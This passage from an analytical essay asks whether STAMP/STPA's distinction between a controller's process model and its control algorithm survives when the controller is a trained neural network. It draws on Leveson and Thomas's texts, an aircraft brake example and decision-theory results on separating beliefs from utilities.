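# Whether STAMP's separation of control algorithm from process model holds for neural networks

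## How STAMP explains an unsafe action, and what a neural network changes

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of accident causation in safety engineering, developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. Its central claim is that accidents come from inadequate control over how a system behaves, and broken parts are only one source of inadequate control. Leveson's 2004 journal article *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* sets out the theory's concepts and classifies the ways control goes wrong. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Engineers mostly use it before any accident, to work out how a system could cause harm while they can still change the design.

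STAMP traces unsafe actions that come from a controller's own reasoning to two main causes. Either the control algorithm, which makes the decisions, is faulty, or the process model, which holds the information those decisions depend on, doesn't match the world. In conventional software, an engineer can often point to the line of code that contains a rule and the variable that stores a piece of information. A neural network acquires both through training, in a single set of numbers, and it is not obvious that the two causes remain distinct.

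### Accidents without a broken part

Older methods of safety analysis treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank ruptures under pressure. The natural way to prevent such an accident is then to make the parts more reliable or to put a barrier between one event and the next.

Leveson objects that many accidents in computer-controlled systems involve no failed part. One of her examples is a batch chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence,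 it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere, even though every component, including the software, had met its specification.

In STAMP, the cause of such an accident is a missing or unenforced safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to stay safe. Here the constraint was that water must flow to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the software had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. More reliable valves would not have prevented the accident.

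### The control loop

A controller is whatever enforces such constraints, whether a person, a program or an organisation. It sends control actions to a controlled process, usually through actuators such as valves, and receives feedback, usually through sensors. These loops form a hierarchy. Air traffic control directs the flight crew, the crew directs the aircraft's automation, and the automation directs the brakes, so the automation is both a controller and a controlled process.

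*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard guide to the method, says that the control algorithm "represents the controller's decision-making process" and determines which control actions to provide. The process model represents "the controller's internal beliefs used to make decisions", which may concern the controlled process, other parts of the system or the environment. For a human controller, engineers usually call the process model a mental model and the control algorithm procedures or decision-making rules, but the roles are the same.

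"Belief" is a technical term here and does not imply a mind. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, notes that in software the process model may be stored in the variables that the algorithm uses to choose its actions. A thermostat needs one or two such variables, while air traffic control needs very many. A stored flag that marks an aircraft as landed is a belief in this sense, and it is false if the aircraft is still flying.

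*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a control loop to explain the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. During the descent, the landing legs deployed as planned, but the deployment shook them and their sensors sent a brief signal that the computer interpreted as touchdown. Its process model then showed the craft on the ground, so its control algorithm shut down the descent engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Shutting them down would have been correct after landing, so the error was in the process model. At the English reactor, the control algorithm's response to the oil signal seems to have been at fault, since nothing in Leveson's account suggests that the signal itself was wrong.

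### The four steps of STPA

An analysis begins with the losses that the people concerned want to prevent, such as deaths or a wrecked aircraft, and the hazards that could produce them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. An example is an aircraft decelerating too little after landing.

The second step is to draw the control loops in a diagram that practitioners call the control structure. Leveson and Thomas insist that this is a functional model, not a physical one. Its boxes stand for roles and its arrows for commands and information, whatever hardware carries them.

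In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. There are four ways: the controller does not provide it when safety requires it, provides it when it causes a hazard, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Each unsafe control action needs a context, because a brake command that is vital on landing is dangerous during takeoff. Leveson and Thomas require this context to state the actual conditions, not the controller's belief about them. The analyst should therefore write "brakes during a normal takeoff" rather than "brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing", which mixes the unsafe action with one of its possible causes.

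The analyst looks for causes only in the fourth step, when writing loss scenarios. Some scenarios explain why a controller would issue the unsafe action. Others explain how a correct command could fail to reach the process or have no effect when it arrives. The distinction between beliefs and decision logic belongs to the first group, so it doesn't enter the analysis until this step.

By Leveson's account, STPA is now widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, has sponsored a joint effort by civil aviation authorities to learn and evaluate it. Evidence that it beats older methods is limited. Leveson concedes that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the established method in the process industries. The one she rates highest, from 2022, covered a unit for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Two expert teams analysed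 the same design without knowing that an incident had later occurred. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team anticipated the causes with less than half the people and less than half the time. The comparison covers only one plant, and the summary comes from Leveson, who invented STPA. Still, the causes that the HAZOP team missed included absent or unsafe logic in the automated controllers, which is the kind of cause that analysts using STAMP are supposed to look for.

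### Two lists of causes

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might act unsafely: a physical failure, such as a loss of power; an unsafe command from another controller; an inadequate control algorithm; or an inadequate process model. They also list causes for each of the last two, and Leveson's 2004 classification has a counterpart to each list.

| | Leveson, 2004 | Leveson and Thomas, 2018 |
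|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | Flaw in its creation | The specified algorithm is flawed |
| | The process changes and the algorithm does not | The implementation departs from the specification |
| | Incorrect modification or adaptation | The specified algorithm becomes inadequate over time, through change or degradation |
| Process model | Flaw in its creation | The controller receives incorrect feedback |
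| | Flaw in updating it | The controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback |
| | No allowance for time lags and measurement errors | Feedback arrives late or never |
| | | The necessary feedback does not exist |

The older classification is a numbered tree with three main branches. The first covers inadequate enforcement of constraints, which happens either because nobody identified the hazard (1.1) or because the control actions do not deal with it (1.2). Category 1.2 includes flawed control algorithms (1.2.1), faulty process models (1.2.2) and poor coordination among controllers (1.2.3). The other two branches cover badly executed control actions and inadequate or missing feedback.

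Leveson uses the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket to illustrate both a flawed control algorithm and a false process model. The first flaw arose because Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory from Ariane 4, but the software of its inertial reference system had not changed to match. That system then sent an error message, which the attitude control software treated as data. The attitude control software's model of the launcher's attitude became false, and it issued an unsafe command. In 2004, Leveson considered false process models the more common cause, at least in accidents that arise from interactions between components.

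The two columns differ on whether they include process models that are wrong before any feedback arrives, which will matter for neural networks. In 2018 all four causes of a bad process model concern feedback that was wrong, misread, late or absent. In 2004 Leveson also included models that are wrong from the start, and in 2026 she repeated the point, with poor training of humans and flaws in software as her examples. The Handbook allows for such cases, since its process models include beliefs about how the controlled process behaves as well as beliefs about its present state. But an analyst who worked only from the 2018 list could easily overlook them, including a controller that learned a false model of the world from its training data.

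### One missing brake command, explained twice

Leveson and Thomas use an aircraft's wheel brakes as an extended example. The controller is the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU), a computer with an automatic braking function called Autobrake. Pilots arm Autobrake before landing, and it should apply the brakes once the aircraft is on the runway. The BSCU also has an anti-skid function, which pulses the brakes when the wheels skid. It determines what the aircraft is doing from signals that include wheel speed and weight on the wheels.

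The unsafe control action is that the BSCU does not provide the brake command when the aircraft is rolling along the runway after touchdown with Autobrake armed. The hazard is insufficient deceleration, and the loss could be the aircraft running off the end of the runway.

One explanation is that the BSCU's process model wrongly represents the aircraft as stopped. During anti-skid operation, the wheel speed signal may drop to zero for a moment while the aircraft is still moving fast. The signal accurately reports wheel speed, but the BSCU uses it to update its process model to "stopped". The control algorithm then sends no brake command, which would be correct if the aircraft were stationary.

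The brakes also stay off if the process model still represents the aircraft as airborne because no indication of touchdown has arrived. Leveson and Thomas list several ways this can happen. The wheels may hydroplane on a wet runway and spin too slowly to register a landing. A filter may delay the wheel speed signal. A crosswind landing may produce conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is on the ground, or a sensor may fail. In each case, the algorithm still does what it should for the situation in the process model.

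The same omission can result from a fault in the control algorithm. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which an algorithm takes for granted that its earlier commands succeeded. For example, the BSCU sends a brake command that has no effect, and the algorithm does not send another because it proceeds as though braking were under way. They classify this as a control algorithm flaw, although their wording, that the BSCU "incorrectly assumes" the earlier command worked, sounds much like a description of a belief. In a clearer case from the same chapter, a fault light correctly indicates that the BSCU is malfunctioning, but the pilots leave the BSCU on because their procedures include no instruction to turn it off. This can happen without any mistaken belief about the BSCU.

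The three versions of the missing brake command look identical from the runway, but each needs a different repair. If the BSCU's process model wrongly shows the aircraft as stopped, an engineer would change how the BSCU interprets wheel speed, perhaps by requiring a zero reading to persist for some time or by checking it against an inertial sensor that measures the aircraft's motion. If the process model wrongly shows the aircraft as in the air, the engineer would provide better evidence of touchdown, through another sensor, a faster filter, or a way to resolve conflicting signals. If the control algorithm is flawed, the engineer would rewrite the rule so that the BSCU keeps commanding the brakes until the aircraft has slowed.

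Repairing the wrong part would leave the hazard in place. If the BSCU's process model wrongly has the aircraft parked, refining the rule "brake while rolling" won't help, because the rule is already correct. A better wheel speed sensor won't help an algorithm that never checks wheel speed before treating its task as complete. The two kinds of flaw can overlap, however. Leveson and Thomas note that the flaw of trusting earlier commands is worst when no feedback shows whether they worked. A sensible fix would add that feedback and change the algorithm to use it.

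Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, has since reorganised the search for causes around much the same practical concern. The analyst first asks whether the feedback to the controller matched the true situation. If it did not, the analyst examines the sensors and whatever lies behind them. If it did, the analyst asks why the controller would make this decision. Possible causes include its responsibilities, control algorithm, process model and way of interpreting inputs. At each stage the analyst looks for a solution, such as a new requirement, a different type of feedback or a changed responsibility, and goes into finer detail only if there is none. Thomas reports that in eight years of trials, on projects from nuclear power to cars, the procedure always found scenarios that analysts had previously overlooked.

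### What training changes

All this presupposes that someone can look inside the controller, or at least at its specification, and find the two parts. For the BSCU the picture is simple enough to write down. Let x stand for the signals coming in, m for the contents of the process model and a for the command going out. Leaving aside pilot inputs and stored history, the software computes

m = U(x), and then a = A(m).

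U updates the process model m, and A is the control algorithm. An engineer can print out m during a landing and compare it with the runway. If m is wrong, the fault lies in U or in the signals. If m is right and the action a is unsafe, the fault lies in A.

A neural network instead computes its output through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a further simple operation. Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses them one by one. It starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them in small steps, over a great many examples or trials, to improve a score that the developers have defined, such as how closely the network copies human drivers or how much reward it collects in a simulator. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The values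 that the units compute from the weights and the current input are called activations, and they change with every new input.

For a learned controller, a controller whose behaviour comes from training a neural network and not from written rules, the formula is

a = f(x; w),

where w is the whole set of weights, possibly billions of them. Researchers call the mapping from inputs to actions a policy. The term is easy to confuse with the control algorithm, but it covers more. The policy is everything that happens between signal and command, U and A together, and the formula contains no m.

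The network may still have a process model. A trained Autobrake that performed well on wet runways and in crosswinds might well have a pattern in its activations that tracks whether the aircraft is on the ground, but no engineer would have put it there or labeled it. The process model would also be split between the activations and the weights. For Leveson, a process model includes both the current state of the process and the ways that state can change. The current state varies from moment to moment, so it would have to show up in the activations. Knowledge of how the state can change, such as how quickly an aircraft slows on ice, is lasting, so it would be in the weights, along with the decision logic.

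How much this matters depends on the architecture. A modular controller has separate components for perception and planning. In a self-driving car, one network might turn camera images into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, and a planner, learned or hand-written, would then choose a path. This list serves as m. An engineer can check it against a recording of the street and tell whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian or detected one and drove on. An end-to-end controller uses one network to turn sensor input into actions, and it has no such list unless its developers train it to produce one. Many designs fall between these two. Even in a modular system, a learned planner can encode assumptions about what other drivers will do, so the list may not contain the entire process model.

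The control structure diagram does not show any of this. In his introductory slides, Thomas draws a self-driving car's Baidu Apollo 2.0 software as a single box, with safety drivers above it and the vehicle below, and overlays the generic control loop, including the process model and control algorithm. Because the diagram is functional, an analyst could draw the same box around an end-to-end network without breaking the method's rules. The diagram would not establish whether anything inside the network corresponds to a process model or a control algorithm.

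Suppose an end-to-end Autobrake fails to brake on a wet runway. Its engineers would probably add wet landings to the training data and retrain it. The failure may well go away, but retraining can alter any of the weights. The engineers would not know whether they had corrected how the network detects touchdown, changed what it does after touchdown, or made some other change that hides the problem but will fail on the next unusual runway.

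The first of two questions is whether anyone can still tell a control algorithm flaw from a process model flaw when one set of weights produces both. A controller's beliefs and decision logic can be separate in three senses, and a controller may meet one but not another. They are physically separate if they are located in different parts of the controller. They are causally separate if an engineer can change one without changing the other, with the predicted effect on behaviour. They are descriptively separate if splitting behaviour into beliefs and logic helps an analyst to predict or explain it, however the controller works internally.

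The second question is whether "flawed design" means anything for logic that nobody wrote. Leveson and Thomas list three causes of an inadequate control algorithm, and all three refer to a specified algorithm that was wrong from the start, was implemented wrongly or became inadequate over time. The developers of a learned controller specify the data, the score and the network's architecture, but training produces the rule for when to brake.

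## How strictly STAMP's own texts separate beliefs from decision logic

The two equations for the brake computer, m = U(x) and a = A(m), separate beliefs from decision logic more strictly than Leveson and Thomas do. They put some decision rules in the process model and some beliefs in the control algorithm, and they place U, the step that turns signals into beliefs, sometimes in one and sometimes in the other. They were writing about conventional software and human operators, so the loose separation did not begin with neural networks.

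### Rules inside the process model

In 2004, Leveson listed four things that a controller needs: a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. The controller must "be (or contain)" this model, a condition she takes from the systems theorists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. If a controller is itself the model, it has no separate part to hold the control algorithm. Leveson also allows the model to be embedded in the control logic, so an engineer who inspected such a controller might find only logic.

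Her account of the model's contents further blurs the line between beliefs and decision logic. Besides the present state and the ways it can change, the model includes the control laws, which are the required relationships among the system's variables. For example, the power must never be on when the access door is open. This is a rule about what should happen, not a belief about the current state, such as "the door is open". A controller without the rule could have accurate information about both the door and the power and still leave the power on. Most engineers would probably call that bad decision logic, but on Leveson's list it is a gap in the process model.

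The same overlap appears in her account of how process models go wrong. She writes that the most common problem is an incomplete model, which she explains as "not defining appropriate behavior for all possible process states". But a control algorithm is more or less a definition of appropriate behaviour for each state. She also puts software requirements errors under process models, and says that when a model is wrong from the beginning, the controller's design is itself flawed.

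This affects how much weight to give her judgement that false process models cause more accidents than flawed algorithms do, because some of the flaws classed as false models may instead be missing rules. But she offered the classification to help investigators find causes and see how they relate, and listing one cause twice does little harm for that purpose.

### The gains of a PID controller

In a footnote to chapter 2 of the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) make the opposite move and treat what looks like a pure decision rule as a set of beliefs. The footnote concerns the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard device for holding some quantity at a target. The controller measures the gap e between the target and the actual value, and computes its command as

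a = K₁ × e + K₂ × (the sum of past gaps) + K₃ × (the rate at which e is changing).

The K₁ term responds to the present gap, the K₂ term to a gap that persists, and the K₃ term to a gap that is closing or widening. Engineers choose the three K's, called gains, by tuning. Leveson and Thomas write that the PID terms "represent beliefs about the dynamics of the controlled process", and they suggest treating tuning problems as process model flaws. It would also be natural to count the gains as part of the control algorithm, since the gains and one line of arithmetic make up the whole controller.

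A simplified case shows why this makes sense. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a set level by adding or draining water, and uses only the first term, with gain K. Each unit of command changes the level by b centimetres per step. When the level is off by e, the controller issues the command K × e, which leaves a gap of (1 − bK) × e. An engineer who believes that b is 1 sets K = 1 to close the gap in one step. Later a maintenance crew fits a larger valve, and b becomes 2.4. A shortfall of 10 cm now becomes an overshoot of 14 cm, then a shortfall of 19.6 cm, and the swings keep growing. The controller is acting on a false belief about the valve, and that belief exists only in K.

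However, K also reflects what the engineer wanted. The engineer sets K = c/b̂, where b̂ is the believed value of b and c is the share of the gap to close at each step. A colleague who believed that b was 0.5 and wanted to close only half the gap at each step would also set K = 1. The two engineers would build identical controllers despite disagreeing about both the valve and the goal.

The larger valve also fits the Handbook's list of control algorithm flaws. One of the three is a control algorithm that becomes inadequate because something has changed, so an analyst could file the tank's overflow under either heading.

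### Where updating belongs

The Handbook's chapter 2 and Appendix G, a later and more detailed guide to finding causes, differ over the assumption that an earlier command worked. In chapter 2, Leveson and Thomas call this assumption a common control algorithm flaw. On the same page, they include beliefs about "previous behaviors or actions" among those that can make a process model false.

That chapter's definition of the algorithm offers one way to reconcile the two. The algorithm selects actions using the process model, previous control inputs and outputs, and other factors, so it could consult its own record of past commands without going through the process model. On this reading, the correct label depends on whether the programmer stored "I have commanded braking" or "the aircraft is braking".

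In a similar example in Appendix G, an aircraft's flight control system commands the elevator, a control surface on the tail, to move by some number of degrees, and may then assume that it has moved by exactly that amount. Here Leveson and Thomas describe the error as a faulty update of the process model. They also write that the automated control algorithm both generates control actions and keeps the controller's models accurate. They say that updating is part of the algorithm by definition, and that "if it is separate, that won't matter".

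The algorithm in Appendix G includes both U and A from the equations. In chapter 2 it is closer to A alone, because that chapter lists misinterpreted feedback among the causes of a bad process model. When the brake computer reads a brief zero in wheel speed as "stopped", the error is therefore a process model flaw according to chapter 2, but a failure in the algorithm's updating function according to Appendix G.

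These descriptions are compatible, since bad updating is what makes the process model false. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to stop at "flawed process model" but to find out why the model is flawed. Still, two analysts counting flaws by category could reach different totals for the same system if they followed different parts of the Handbook.

Some of a controller's beliefs don't come from its algorithm. Before a Space Shuttle launch, engineers loaded flight data directly into the software. TCAS, the system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, starts with values for an aircraft on the ground, which are wrong if pilots restart it in the air. An analyst could classify that error as a false belief or as a bad rule for choosing the starting values.

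### Human operators

A human controller, such as a pilot, has no program for an analyst to consult. In *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 MIT thesis, France observed that STPA offered little guidance on why people behave as they do, and developed an extension to provide it. Thomas originally suggested the extension, according to Stoll's *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (2020). The extension divides a human controller into three parts for the analyst to examine: how the operator chooses control actions, what the operator believes (the mental models), and how the operator forms and updates those beliefs.

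*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), by a team from General Motors and MIT that included France and Thomas, applies an early version of the procedure to a driver who does not brake when a self-parking car fails to react to an obstacle. The analysis starts with the driver's beliefs. For example, the driver may think the parking system is on when it has switched itself off, because they missed the change or noticed it but did not understand it. The analysis then supposes that the driver knows the system is on, that it has not reacted, and that there is an obstacle in the way. If the driver still does not brake, the fault should lie in the choice of action.

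In principle this is a good test, because a decision flaw is whatever flaw remains once the beliefs are correct. The explanations that Green and colleagues then offer do not pass it well. One is that the driver does not know the brake works while the parking system is on, which is a false belief. Another is that the driver is still waiting for the system to act. In that case the driver presumably expects it to act, and the team elsewhere lists "will brake automatically" as a mistaken belief about the system's behaviour. The third, that the driver decides to switch the system off instead of braking, does look like a choice, though even this could depend on a belief about how much time is left.

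The extension's aim may explain why beliefs keep appearing. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied it to pilots recovering from a stall, with scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447. They wanted to understand why unsafe behaviour can seem appropriate at the time. An action usually seems appropriate because of what the person believes, so an analyst who keeps asking why a choice made sense will tend to find another belief behind it.

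A year later, Leveson and Thomas merged two of the three parts, deciding and interpreting. In Appendix G, a single component of the human controller both generates actions and updates the mental models, because these functions "have important interactions that can be lost in such a separation". As an example, Leveson and Thomas describe an operator who gives a command and, without noticing, comes to believe that the machine has obeyed. The diagram still shows the mental models separately, so beliefs remain distinct.

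### Sorting by feedback first

Thomas's newer procedure, in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2024), begins with the feedback and so postpones the question of what is inside the controller. Class 1 covers scenarios in which an input correctly showed the situation, and Class 2 covers those in which it did not. Classes 3 and 4 cover what happens after the command leaves the controller.

To choose between Class 1 and Class 2, an analyst needs to know what was really happening and what signals reached the controller. Thomas compares this stage to a transfer function, which describes a component only by how its outputs depend on its inputs. The analyst does not need to look inside the controller, so the same sorting is possible for a neural network, though it may be harder. A touchdown signal either indicates a landing or does not, but an analyst has to judge whether a dark, blurred camera image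 "correctly showed" a pedestrian.

Class 1 of this initial sorting combines flaws in beliefs with flaws in decision logic. It includes controllers that misread good signals and controllers that read them properly but then choose badly. The analyst distinguishes the two only when refining the scenario into more specific causes. For some projects, Thomas thinks it may be enough to ask people who know the system why it would make such a decision. On one real project this took under 15 minutes.

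The initial sorting into Classes 1 and 2 covers every unsafe control action, because an input either shows the situation adequately or does not. Thomas suggests that the formal structure could even support mathematical proofs that the scenarios are complete. But his list of causes inside the controller is open-ended, since it finishes with "Etc."

The refined categories improve on the 2018 lists in some ways. They cover a process model that starts with a wrong default before any feedback arrives, which the Handbook's list of causes left out. They also separate the controller's responsibilities, such as the end states it is meant to bring about, from the algorithm that pursues them. Thomas allows that a controller may develop and change its own responsibilities as needed.

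But a more precise category does not always lead to a more precise repair. In one of Thomas's examples, based on Mars Polar Lander, the thruster controller stops listening to the touchdown sensors if anything flags a fault during the descent. He classifies this as a problem with updating the process model. The possible repairs he lists are spread across the controller:

| Part of the controller | Possible repair |
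|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Provide a way to clear the fault |
| Updating of the process model | Ignore faults when shutting down the thrusters |
| Control algorithm | Accept agreement between two of the three sensors |
| Other inputs | Use the radar altimeter as a backup |

Thomas also uses the real Mars Polar Lander accident to illustrate both Class 1 and Class 2. The false touchdown signal belongs in Class 2, and one remedy is to filter out very brief signals. For Class 1, he proposes a requirement that the software must not cut the thrusters without an active landing indication. He reports that the actual software lacked this requirement and that the omission contributed to the crash. Assigning the accident to a single class would therefore leave out part of the explanation.

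### Which kind of separation STAMP needs

Leveson and Thomas's use of the categories "control algorithm" and "process model" shows what the method requires, although they do not distinguish between physical, causal and descriptive separation.

STAMP does not require the process model to be physically separate from the control algorithm. Leveson allows the model to be embedded in the control logic, and a PID gain can combine a belief and a goal in one number. The control structure is functional, and Thomas's slides introduce the control loop under the heading "Enabling abstraction".

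Descriptive separation is indispensable because analysts rely on it whenever they write that a controller acted as it did because of what it believed. They need some U and A for which A(U(x)) matches the controller's actual commands, at least in the situations under study. Any controller meets this condition trivially if U passes the signals through unchanged and A is the entire controller. The description is informative only if m, the output of U, consists of claims about the world that can be true or false, and those claims help predict what the controller will do in new situations.

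Causal separation matters when engineers want to repair the controller. Thomas asks analysts to consider solutions that include requirements beginning "Control Algorithm must" or "Process Model must". To meet a requirement on the process model without disturbing the control algorithm, an engineer has to be able to replace U with a better U′ while A still responds to each m as before. The engineer can then predict the new command, A(U′(x)). Repairs outside the controller don't need causal separation. For Mars Polar Lander, for example, Thomas suggests a mechanical device that prevents the thrusters from shutting off before the craft has landed, which would work whatever the software's process model contained.

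Physical separation does not guarantee causal separation. If a team trains two software modules together and they exchange numbers in a format nobody designed, retraining one module can change what the numbers mean and leave the other unable to use them, even if the modules are in different files. Conversely, the tank controller stores only K, but an engineer who still has the original calculation can correct b̂, leave c alone and work out a new gain.

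### Can reading the code settle it?

The loose boundary may matter little in written software, because engineers can read the code. Suppose two analysts disagree about whether the brake computer that relies on its earlier command has a control algorithm flaw or a process model flaw. The program might set a variable called "braking" to true as soon as it sends the command, or it might have no such variable and simply move on to its next step. In both cases, the analysts can identify the responsible lines, predict what a change would do, and test it. They would probably agree about the repair even if they still disagreed about the label.

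Leveson and Thomas rely on much the same point in Appendix G. They say that people can check an automated controller's algorithm to make sure it does not assume its commands have worked, but that this assumption is harder to rule out in human mental processing. They add in a footnote that software is easier to implement or change, and might be easier to verify, if its designers separate its functions logically.

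This is a good reply for most conventional software, and it helps explain why such loose definitions have been enough for STAMP. But someone who reads K = 1 in the tank controller's code would still need the design notes to learn what the engineer believed about the valve and how cautious the engineer meant to be. Leveson also warned in 2004 that it is quite easy to build software so complex that nobody can determine how it will behave under all conditions.

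As with a human operator, nobody has written down a learned controller's beliefs or rules. Engineers can examine the controller much more easily than a person, though, because they can copy it, read every weight and activation, and run it on the same input as often as they like. It lacks the meaningful names and orderly structure that a programmer gives to code, so they have to work out its beliefs and rules through observation and experiment.

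## Whether behaviour alone can reveal which kind of flaw is present

Watching a controller act is the easiest way to study it because it doesn't require access to the controller's weights. But for a single kind of decision, a false belief and a faulty decision rule can produce exactly the same actions, however long anyone watches. The tank controller's gain K was a small example, since it combined a belief about the valve with a choice about how fast to act. Economists and AI researchers have proved more general versions of this result. Each way around the problem relies on an assumption about the controller that its behaviour can't fully confirm.

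### Two cars that brake alike

Suppose a self-driving car has to decide whether to brake for a pedestrian who may step into its path. Needless braking costs 5 units, and hitting the pedestrian costs 100. Let p be the probability that the pedestrian steps out. Braking has an expected cost of 5 × (1 − p), because it is needless only if the pedestrian stays on the kerb. Driving on has an expected cost of 100 × p. The car should therefore brake when

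p/(1 − p) > 5/100.

The left side is the odds that the pedestrian steps out, and the right side is a cost ratio, r = 0.05. If p is 10%, the odds are 1/9, or about 0.111, which is more than r, so the car should brake.

Two faulty controllers fail to brake when they should. Controller A multiplies the true odds of 0.111 by 0.4 and gets 0.044, which is below the correct threshold of 0.05, so it does not brake. Its decision rule is correct, so STAMP would class the fault as a process model flaw. Controller B has the right odds but uses a threshold of 0.125, perhaps because training left it with a collision cost of 40 instead of 100. Since 0.111 is below 0.125, it does not brake either, but its fault is in the control algorithm.

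Testing the cars in more situations will not reveal which flaw each one has, because they always act the same way. For any input x with true odds o(x), Controller A brakes when 0.4 × o(x) > 0.05. This is equivalent to o(x) > 0.125, which is Controller B's rule. Both cars wrongly drive on when the true probability is between about 4.8% and 11.1%, and both act correctly otherwise. Any controller that multiplies the true odds by k and uses a ratio r behaves the same way if r/k = 0.125. For example, a controller that doubles the true odds and uses a ratio of 0.25 overestimates the danger but still brakes too rarely.

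Which flaw each car has can matter even if the cars always act alike. An engineer could make Controller A brake correctly by lowering its ratio to 0.02, because 0.4 × o > 0.02 is the same condition as o > 0.05. But the false belief would remain. If a later update corrected the car's predictions and left the ratio at 0.02, the car would brake for pedestrians with only a 2% chance of stepping out.

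Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, found a similar danger in employment-style contracts. If the designer of an incentive contract attributes beliefs and values to the other party that fit a standard model of choice but are not the real ones, the contract can lead that party to act against the designer's interests.

### State-dependent utility

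The best-known account of how choices reveal beliefs comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1954. Savage considered a person choosing among acts, where an act f yields some consequence f(s) in each possible state of the world s. He proved that if the person's preferences satisfy certain postulates, the person chooses as though maximising

the sum over all states of π(s) × u(f(s)),

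where π is a probability and u is a utility, a measure of how good each consequence is. Only one π fits, so the theorem appears to offer a way to work out beliefs from choices. But π is unique only if u is the same in every state, so that $50 is worth as much to the person whatever else happens.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines what happens without that assumption, using a case that Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to know what Mr Smith, a surgeon, thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. Mr Smith thinks the chances are even, but he would enjoy money half as much if his wife died. He therefore bets exactly like someone who values money equally in both cases and thinks success is twice as likely as failure. His choices satisfy all of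 Savage's postulates, and the decision theorist would tell Mrs Smith that her husband gives her a two-thirds chance of survival. If Mr Smith would be too devastated to care about money at all if his wife died, the decision theorist would conclude that he considers failure impossible.

Some changes in values can be detected from behaviour. Suppose that Mr Smith would instead become more cautious with money after his wife's death, so that x dollars would be worth only √x to him. He thinks she has an even chance of dying, and that another event, which can occur only if she lives, has a one-in-ten chance. With a prize of $100, he would rather bet on that event than on her death. With a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death. Changing the prize can't make an event more or less likely, so an observer would know that something was wrong. A constant factor, such as Mr Smith's halved enjoyment,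 can't be detected this way because it doesn't make his preferred bet depend on the size of the prize.

An agent's choices stay the same if we multiply the probability of each state s by a positive number a(s), rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and divide the utilities in each state by its a(s). The number can differ between states. In the example of the two cars, using a = 0.4 for the state in which the pedestrian steps out and a = 1 for the other turns Controller B into Controller A, because the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.044 and the collision cost rises from 40 to 100. Baccelli concludes that even preferences that satisfy all of Savage's postulates support only one firm inference about beliefs: if the stakes on an event affect what the agent chooses, the agent gives that event a probability above zero.

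Savage answered by describing the consequences more fully, as "$50 and the operation has failed" instead of "$50". Baccelli objects that this creates impossible options, such as a bet that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails.

Other economists have looked for extra information that would identify a person's probabilities and utilities. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, derive the two together, but they require the person's actual preferences to agree with those the person would have under some hypothetical probabilities. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the choice of those hypothetical probabilities is arbitrary, so the method does not guarantee a unique answer. It also shows that a different system, by Karni and Schmeidler, guarantees one.

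In Karni and Schmeidler's system, Mr Smith compares lotteries with stated probabilities over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". His own opinion of the operation plays no part, so his answers reveal how much he values money if the operation succeeds and if it fails. The decision theorist can then divide those values out of his real bets to find his belief. The weakness is that he could never face some of these choices, because he would have to hold one set of beliefs with one prospect and a different set with the other.

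The economist Jacques Drèze tried another way to identify people's beliefs from their choices, by considering people who can influence the events they bet on. For example, an archer who will win $100 for missing a target can miss on purpose. Drèze (1987) develops the theory in *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences*. A survey by Drèze and Rustichini confirms that observable choices do not identify probabilities when the agent has no such influence. A car has some influence, because slowing down early may change what a pedestrian does. But in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues that influence over events is not, in general, enough to identify beliefs.

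### Any goal fits any behaviour

Savage's agents are coherent, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that requirement. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what an agent is pursuing from how it behaves. A reward function R represents what the agent is pursuing by scoring each action in each state. A planner p, which includes all of the agent's skill, bias and error, converts a reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

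Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more data would add nothing. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy.

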